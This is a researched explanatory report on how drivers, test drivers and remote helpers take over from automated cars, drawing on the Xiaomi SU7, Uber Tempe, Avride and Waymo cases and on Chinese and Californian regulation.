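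These steps overlap, and a driver can easily take the wheel before understanding the scene. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on how cars and drivers hand over control, separates where drivers are looking from whether they understand the scene, intend to step in and can handle the car. These come back at different rates, so Feng considers the first touch of the wheel or brake an incomplete measure of whether someone is ready to drive. In Feng's example, which also involves roadworks, a car asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may just be doing what the car asked.

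Most experiments measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, because it is easy to detect. The action counts once the driver has turned the wheel or pressed the brake by a small set amount. By that measure, the Xiaomi driver took over very quickly.

It is harder to say whether she did the right thing. Zhu Xichan, a professor of car safety at Tongji University in Shanghai, told reporters that the warning left her too little time, but also that she braked at only about 30% and so lost too little speed. If she had braked fully one second after the warning, with 32 metres left, she would still have hit the barrier at about 77 km/h, even on a dry road with brakes that worked instantly. A crash at that speed has over a third less energy than one at 97 km/h and is perhaps more survivable. Steering might have avoided the barrier if she had known at once where to go and the way was clear.

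Some people online blamed the driver's inexperience and said she had held a licence for only three months. Her mother said she had been licensed since July 2022 and had driven the SU7 alone from Wuhan to Foshan, in the far south of China. More practice might have taught her to brake harder, but she would still have had the same distance in which to stop.

### How long takeovers take

The usual baseline for takeover time is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis in which Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds across experimental conditions, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone.

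The mean takeover time is hard to use because it depends on urgency. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so one who takes eight seconds after a relaxed request might manage in two if a lorry is in the way. The faster takeover isn't necessarily better, since the driver may have skipped most of the looking and deciding. If an engineer uses the average from urgent experiments as the time drivers need, the car will give them just enough time for a hasty reaction. A warning timed for the average driver will also come too late for many slower drivers.

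TechNode cites a similar figure from NHTSA, an average of 2.3 seconds for drivers to respond to an urgent alert when there was no danger outside the car.

At 116 km/h a car travels 32 metres every second. Ignoring any braking by the car itself, the distances work out as follows:

| Time after the warning | What happens at that time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The Xiaomi driver's first action, at the latest by Xiaomi's account | 32 metres |
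| 2 seconds | The car reaches the barrier | 64 metres |
| 2.3 seconds | Average first action in NHTSA's figure | 74 metres |
| 2.7 seconds | Average first action across the 129 studies | 87 metres |
| 10 seconds | Minimum notice suggested by Chinese guidelines in 2024 | 322 metres |

An average driver would have hit the barrier before doing anything, even though the car slowed down a little. Someone who first pressed the brake after 2.7 seconds would have needed 87 metres to react and at least another 58 to stop. The total of 145 metres is more than twice the distance the Xiaomi driver had.

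The ten-second guideline comes from TechNode's report. With that much notice, the same average driver would have 235 metres left after reacting, and could stop by braking at about a quarter of full force. They could also spend several seconds looking for the diversion before braking. But the guideline may not have been meant for cars like the SU7. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* dates an earlier, non-binding standard for Level 3 and 4 cars to the same month, September 2024, so the ten seconds probably applied to drivers who are allowed to look away.

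### Do simulators get these times wrong?

Much of this research uses driving simulators, so the takeover times it measures may be too long or too short. People may respond more slowly in a simulator than they would with a real barrier in front of them, because nobody can get hurt. They may also respond faster than they would on the road, because they know they are in an experiment on automated driving and that the car is likely to hand over control at some point.

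The setup of a recent experiment shows how large the second problem could be. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people drove a simulated Level 3 car. They practised for 15 minutes, then took back control several times in one session, on a route with two sets of roadworks and a traffic jam. Since practice makes takeovers faster, times from a session like this would probably underestimate how long a driver needs after months without a takeover.

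Cai and colleagues measured where drivers looked, not how fast they took over. They gave the drivers no film or game, but the drivers still looked for long periods at the tablet showing the car's status while it drove itself. During takeovers, they looked back and forth between the road and the displays.

Drivers on real roads seem to do something similar. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), in which drivers on public roads directed 41% of their gaze at the road while the car drove itself, against 75% when they drove by hand. When the car issued a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40%, then fell below 30% once they had control. The request therefore draws drivers' eyes to the dashboard just when they need to look outside. The agreement between the two studies gives some reason to trust simulators on the order of events, but little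 evidence on whether their timings are accurate.

The Xiaomi driver's one-second reaction was faster than most averages from experiments, which might suggest that real danger speeds people up. But this is only one case, and she may have seen the barrier before the warning sounded, which would mean she took longer than one second to react. My best guess is that simulator studies are roughly right about how quickly people take an urgent first action when they expect to need one, but underestimate how long people take when they don't. The evidence here isn't enough to be sure.

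The conclusion that the warning came too late doesn't depend on simulator studies. The driver acted within about a second, faster than almost any experiment would lead us to expect of an average driver, and she still didn't have enough distance to stop.

### Whether the driver was watching

The driver had a little over two seconds to respond after the warning. But a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road without waiting for a warning, so an attentive driver's response time starts when the roadworks come into view. If she could have recognised the closure from 200 metres away, she would have had about six seconds, enough to brake to a stop. Xiaomi's timeline doesn't include how visible the roadworks were or where she was looking.

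The crash therefore counts as a missed intervention, because she stepped in too late, but it is weak evidence of over-reliance. The two earlier warnings add little to that evidence. The first was for distraction, and the second, more than eight minutes later, was to hold the wheel. The second came more than seven and a half minutes before the crash. She covered about 33 km with the system on, or about 16 km per warning. In the American study of cars that require hands on the wheel, drivers received a first warning about every 5 km. The systems differ too much for a proper comparison, but nothing in her record stands out as reckless. The absence of later warnings doesn't prove that she was attentive either, as the Philadelphia driver's phone showed.

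Zhu argued that the car should have stopped her from using the system once two or more warnings for prolonged distraction had failed. This could help with drivers who ignore warnings. But a rule that counted any two warnings, however far apart, would lock out a large share of ordinary drivers within minutes. Xiaomi's log also doesn't show that she ignored either of her warnings.

A later Chinese crash is a much clearer case of over-reliance. At about 4 am on 2 October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 ran into a heavy truck on an expressway in Jiangxi province, killing three people. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026), which draws on the official investigation, reports that the driver took both hands off the wheel 26 seconds after switching on the driver assistance and kept them off for 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on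 Safety, Liability* reports that the truck had broken down in the lane and that the car failed to detect it. Investigators named over-reliance and distraction as primary causes. An earlier warning might have prevented both this crash and the Xiaomi one. The Changan driver could also have avoided the crash by supervising the car as Level 2 requires, but whether the Xiaomi driver could have done so depends on how far ahead she could see.

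### What China changed

The first response came within days of the crash, during a public holiday, when expressways in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang displayed signs telling drivers to switch off driver assistance before roadworks, according to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (2025). Most cars would probably get through most roadworks without help, so drivers who obey the signs will make many unnecessary interventions. But these do little harm, since the driver takes over on a clear stretch of road with plenty of time.

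In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. Carmakers had promoted Level 2 cars with phrases such as "zero takeovers" and suggested that owners could hold meetings or answer email on the way to work, according to the newspaper article *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025). City News Service expects the standards that followed in 2026 to end the use of terms like "L2.9" and "hands-free operation". Owners also need to learn how to take over. Zhao cites a survey in which only 25% of consumers said they had received adequate training in using these systems, and 41% said they had received none.

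The binding rules took longer, and as of December 2026 the three main ones have yet to take effect:

| Standard | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | 1 January 2027 | Minimum requirements for functions, data recording, interaction with the driver, instructions and training |
| Level 3 and 4 automation | 1 July 2027 | Driving at least as safely as a competent, attentive person; Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over |
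| Automatic emergency braking | 1 January 2028 | Emergency braking on all light vehicles |

The Level 2 standard will affect the most drivers. About 70% of new passenger cars in China have a Level 2 system, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), and more than 30% have a version that follows a navigation route, as the SU7's did. The rules on data recording could make future crashes easier to reconstruct, especially if investigators rather than the manufacturer publish the results.

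SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* describes the braking standard, which makes emergency braking compulsory where it was previously optional. That alone would not have helped in Anhui, where the car already had emergency braking but the system did not respond to barriers. Whether the standard would help in a crash like that depends on which obstacles the system must recognise and how often it may brake unnecessarily.

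Liability has become clearer, though mostly for cars with more automation than the SU7. Shortly after the crash, *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报, quoted industry experts who said that no rule settled who was responsible when a driver didn't respond in time to a takeover request. City News Service reports that carmakers will now bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 2, the driver must still supervise throughout, even if the warning comes late.

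Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles* also reports the requirement that Level 3 cars check whether the driver is ready. This will be difficult to meet in full, because a camera can show that drivers are awake and facing forwards, but not whether they have understood that their lane is about to end. Asking them would help, but as Feng points out, a question takes up some of the time and attention they need for the manoeuvre.

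## Test drivers: the Uber crash in Tempe and takeovers made as a precaution

Companies that develop driverless cars usually test them on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. These test drivers have the same task as the owner of a Level 2 car, but supervising is their job, and their employer can check how well they do it. They should therefore be better able than other drivers to avoid over-reliance.

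### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from video of its driver.

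The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
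| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels mattered more because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly treated the woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although it trained its test drivers to look out for them.

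### Why the car did not brake

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent and that only hard braking could prevent it. Uber had programmed the car to do nothing for one second in this situation. The delay, which Uber called action suppression, gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Ford had the same worry when it designed BlueCruise to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

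The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if braking at up to 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

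Removing the one-second delay would have made a large difference only if Uber had also let the car brake more sharply. Braking at 7 metres per second squared throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, even without the delay.

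The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in Britain got similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

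Each of these decisions reduced needless or conflicting braking by the car but relied on the driver to brake in an emergency. The NTSB accepts that a delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, because false alarms are expected. But it criticizes Uber for removing several layers of protection without making sure that the remaining one, the driver, would be effective.

### What the driver was doing

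The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, so it covered nearly all the time the sensors were tracking the woman the car hit.

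The test driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record unusual events, but its data show that she had not.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure is for a driver who noticed her only when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It is a cautious estimate because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, even though a car covers less ground as it slows. The Volvo could stop in about 70 feet at full braking, so a driver would have had about 2.7 seconds after the curve to start braking. The Xiaomi driver acted in the roughly two seconds between the warning and the crash. The Uber driver had more time but was looking at her phone.

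About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the automation was about to switch off, and the driver took the wheel three seconds later. An alert when the sensors first detected the pedestrian might therefore have saved her. But the car would have had to alert its driver to every object it couldn't identify, and Uber expected drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something.

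The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the test driver's failure to watch the road while she used her phone, which was against the rules. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She would hardly have looked down for 26.5 seconds in a moving car unless she believed the automation was steering.

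Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other drivers breaking the same rule by using phones, even though it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. There is no evidence that it looked at this driver's video before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car: a driver who watched the road and a passenger who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to do it. The second person could also watch the road and, as the NTSB points out, had served as a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Being alone in the car also made it much easier for the driver to watch television.

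The NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also names Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake more sharply, even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so the report is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

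### Replaying a takeover

Test drivers also often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. A company can use the recorded data to estimate what the car would have done alone, a method called counterfactual simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this.

Engineers start with the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. They feed the recorded sensor data into the software version the car was running and simulate its movement over the next few seconds. Then they check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user in the recording. If it doesn't, they conclude that the car would not have hit anyone.

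Even if the simulation shows a crash, there may not have been one on the road, because the other road user might have behaved differently. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't about to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the recording, the car behind never brakes, because it doesn't need to. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind hits it because it still moves as it did in the recording. On a real road, the driver behind would probably have braked.

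Waymo therefore replaces the recorded road user with a model of one who brakes or swerves after a certain reaction time. The choice of reaction time can decide the result, since a slow driver behind the car may hit it when a quick one would not. Waymo's published results use one fixed response for each situation, so an event in which one driver in ten would have hit the car counts as either a contact or no contact, rather than as a tenth of a contact.

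Sometimes the engineers have to guess what state the other driver was in. One night a car in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If Waymo had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no simulated crash.

The method can also miss crashes. Waymo uses the model of human behaviour only after the first check has found an overlap, so the model can remove a contact from the count but cannot add one that the check missed. Some road users may have avoided the car only because they were reacting to what the test driver did. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the method can err in either direction. They worked for Waymo and used its models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

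### How many takeovers prevented a collision

The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with test drivers on board, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues count every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car:

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
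| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In 27 of the simulated cases, the test driver's takeover seems to have prevented any contact. In the other two, a collision happened after the takeover, but the simulation suggests it would have been somewhat worse if the driver had not taken over.

The actual contacts are weak evidence that test drivers failed to intervene when they should have. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while the Waymo car was stopped, and a test driver can do little to prevent that.

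Schwall and colleagues don't give the total number of disengagements, but they say that more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. The 27 that did were therefore less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. According to the simulations, then, for each takeover that prevented a contact, at least 1,000 prevented none.

This doesn't show that Waymo's drivers were nervous, because Schwall and colleagues count every switch to manual control as a disengagement, whatever the reason, and say that only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety. They don't give the fraction, so nobody outside Waymo can work out how often a driver who feared a crash was right.

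Even 1,000 unneeded takeovers for each prevented contact could be worthwhile. Most of the prevented contacts would have been minor, but five of the simulated ones would probably have set off an airbag. A takeover by a trained driver on a quiet road does very little harm, so the threshold for intervening should be low.

### What California's disengagement reports count

From 2014, California required companies with permits to test self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes these as cases in which a test driver took control because of a technical failure "or other concern". The reports leave out testing in other states, on private roads or in simulation, as well as cars that have moved from testing to a deployment permit.

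Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three companies in the year to November 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, presents Nuro's rate as evidence that its cars are not ready to carry passengers. The rate had also worsened, from 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. Nuro's software may well be weaker than its rivals', but harder routes, or drivers told to take over at the slightest doubt, could produce the same numbers. As The Robot Report points out, companies report their own numbers, and a company testing on quieter roads will run into fewer problems than one testing in a busy city centre. The DMV says it did not design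 the reports for comparing companies.

Waymo's figures show how much a disengagement count depends on what the company includes. In California in 2019, its cars drove an average of 13,219 miles per reported disengagement, according to Claims Journal (2020). At that rate, its cars around Phoenix would have had about 460 disengagements that year, but they had more than 27,000, nearly 60 times as many. Differences in the roads can hardly explain so large a gap, especially since the higher count comes from suburban Phoenix. Schwall and colleagues say that California's definition covered only certain disengagements relevant to safety.

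The California DMV now describes its old rule quite differently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced it says that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Waymo's numbers make sense only if the company left out most routine interventions. If companies interpreted the rule differently from one another, that alone could explain much of the gap between Zoox and Nuro.

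Publishing the rate may also have given companies a reason to discourage takeovers. A careful driver who takes over early makes the company look worse than a driver who waits. There is no direct evidence here that any company told its drivers to wait, but the Tempe crash shows why a regulator shouldn't reward waiting.

### What California counts from 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They abolish disengagement reports, which the DMV says gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report system failures, hard braking, and driverless cars that get stuck, along with collisions and miles driven. The state is phasing in some changes. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears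 to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A company must still complete 50,000 miles with a test driver on board before it can test without one, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles.

California now counts a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. A driver who takes over on a vague doubt therefore no longer adds to the company's total. Companies had asked for the change, arguing that the old rule led them to report too many routine events.

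But the new definition may exclude some of the most useful cases. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the Tempe trip. It worked as designed, but the design was poor. If the driver had looked up in time and steered around the woman, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and so it had nothing to report. If the driver had braked hard instead, the event might have shown up in the new data on hard braking. In the version that the DMV proposed in February, these data cover braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.

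### What an early or late takeover costs

When a test driver steps in early, the company cannot see what its car would have done. Waymo recovers some of this information by replaying each disengagement in simulation. It uses these replays to fix faults and adds them to a library for testing later software. But Waymo trusts its simulations only for a few seconds after a takeover. The earlier the driver acts, the longer the simulation has to run before the danger would have arrived, and the more it depends on guesses about what other people would have done.

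These guesses matter when Waymo decides whether to remove the driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo uses simulated collisions to estimate how often its cars would crash on their own, and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers. If the other road users in the simulation are more alert than real ones, the cars will look safer than they are. Waymo says it doesn't base the decision to remove the driver on simulation alone or on road driving alone.

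An intervention can also cause harm, even when it is justified. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. In one of them, the test driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and hit a parked car. That may still have been the best choice available.

A late takeover preserves the evidence of what the car did, but it risks much greater harm than an early one. It can also distort crash records. The Tempe driver grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automation off, so a record of who was in control at the moment of the crash would list it as manual driving. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an analysis for NHTSA, avoids this problem by including crashes in which the automation was on at any point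 in the previous 30 seconds.

### Sixteen crashes with a driver in the seat

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests self-driving cars in Texas and offers rides in some of them through Uber. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with the automation driving and a test driver in the driver's seat. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

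NHTSA's staff watched video of each crash. They saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the way.

A driver was present in all 16 crashes because Avride always has one on board on public roads. Supervision failed to prevent these crashes, but NHTSA's list leaves out every occasion on which a driver took over and prevented one, so it can't be used to work out how often supervision succeeded.

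Avride says its drivers had too little time to intervene. In August it recalled the software on 223 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride filed, says the cars could veer or merge into the next lane without leaving enough room for vehicles already there. This could happen so suddenly that the driver had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Even a driver watching closely may see nothing wrong until the car starts to turn, and may then have less than a second to react if another vehicle is alongside.

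That is plausible for the lane changes, but the recall doesn't cover the other crashes. A driver who is looking ahead can usually see a stopped vehicle or an obstacle for several seconds, as an attentive driver in Tempe could have seen the woman with the bicycle. In those crashes, Avride's drivers either weren't watching or were watching but expected the car to stop, as the drivers did in the study by Victor and colleagues. Neither document reports where the drivers were looking, so we can't tell which. The documents also give different numbers of events, since Avride's filing says that NHTSA cited 21 incidents.

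Avride says it fixed the fault with three software updates, which all its cars had received by 27 April, before the investigation began. The updates restrict sideways movements and block lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. In July Avride began adding an alert that warns the driver when a lane change is about to cause a collision. But it traces the fault to software that could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". The alert will help only if it detects a danger that the software steering the car has missed, and does so early enough for the driver to act.

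## Remote helpers for robotaxis at Waymo and Tesla

Once a company takes the test driver out of its cars, nobody on board can take over. When a car gets stuck or its software can't interpret something, staff in a distant office help. These helpers normally don't look at a car until it sends a request, so inattention is less of a danger than with test drivers. But cars may request help too often, and the answers may be late or wrong.

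In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote helpers, and his office later published their replies. Aurora's arrangement is among the simplest. When one of its driverless trucks encounters something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist replies with information or advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the specialists cannot steer or brake, and that a truck should still reach safety without an answer, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

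### From the car's question to the answer

A Waymo car sends a request when its software detects an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Questions range from trivial ones, such as whether the car is clean, to requests for a path around an obstacle. When the agent answers, the software checks the advice against what the sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. After answering, the agent takes the next request, probably from a different car.

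Waymo's remote agents answer a car's question within "a matter of seconds" on average, according to the company's letter to Markey, and the car stays in control while it waits. Cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, so most requests turn out to be unnecessary. They do little harm as long as agents are free and the waiting cars don't hold up traffic.

A Waymo agent first sees the scene when the request arrives and has only seconds to prepare, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to do so. Waymo measures agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could tempt them to hurry. It also withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake, which gives them a reason to be careful.

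At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car stops or slows down and sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, which leaves agents with the problems that engineers have not yet automated, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

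Connection delays matter much more in remote driving, because the operator has to steer and brake in time. At 10 mph, a car covers about 4.5 metres every second. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the brake command takes another quarter of a second to return, the car travels more than two metres beyond the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The same delays would add only half a second to an agent's answer to a stationary car.

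Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely on public roads. Waymo has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but the cars sometimes also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that they could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting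 for answers added to the congestion.

According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead cites Waymo's data for nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A count of stoppages seems more plausible than a count of cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later, and it is unlikely that half of them were stuck in San Francisco. The cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although some stopped because another robotaxi was in the way.

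People had to go out and retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The overload spread from the cars' requests for help to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which people needed to get those cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

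The mayor asked Waymo to take its cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage*. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

### How a backlog grows

A small example shows how quickly a queue like this can build up. The numbers are invented because Waymo doesn't publish how many requests its cars send or how long agents spend on each one.

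Suppose 10 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, 15 requests arrive every minute, and cars rarely wait long. During a power outage, 30 requests arrive every minute, and the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, arrivals fall back to 15 a minute, but the queue then shrinks by only five a minute.

| Minutes after the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
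|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 (arrivals return to normal) | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 0 | Almost none |

Demand only doubled, but the wait went from almost nothing to a quarter of an hour, and the queue took twice as long to clear as it did to form. In a real queue, some cars would resolve their own questions and drop out, and waiting cars wouldn't keep adding new requests, which would slow the queue's growth. But a car waiting in a junction blocks the cars behind it, and their software may then request help too.

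The company could prevent the backlog by having 15 agents on duty instead of 10, but they would have little to do on most days. It could also take cars off the road when agents are busy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. If agents answered urgent requests first, a car blocking an ambulance could get an answer in half a minute instead of 15 minutes, though the queue would be just as long. The company could also change the software to make the cars send fewer requests. In the example, halving the number sent during the power cut would prevent the backlog.

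Before Waymo explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly. Waymo's later account makes a complete loss of communication unlikely, but poor sorting could have made the overload worse. Smith also points out that when robotaxis block one another, agents may need to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats every car separately.

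### Were the confirmation checks excessive?

Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The checks were reasonable because a dark junction is dangerous, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and on an ordinary day a check takes only a few seconds of an agent's time. But when the agents are already busy, each extra request makes every car behind it in the queue wait longer, so the delays grew when hundreds of cars followed the rule on the same afternoon.

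The checks were probably excessive that day, since Waymo responded by deciding to have its cars request fewer of them. But Waymo hasn't published how often an agent stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, so this isn't certain. The company began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems.

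Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His description fits the shortage of help, but the software also determined what a car did while it waited. A car that had pulled over to the kerb could have waited 15 minutes without blocking an ambulance. Smith says that a system that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3 and not Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out of danger.

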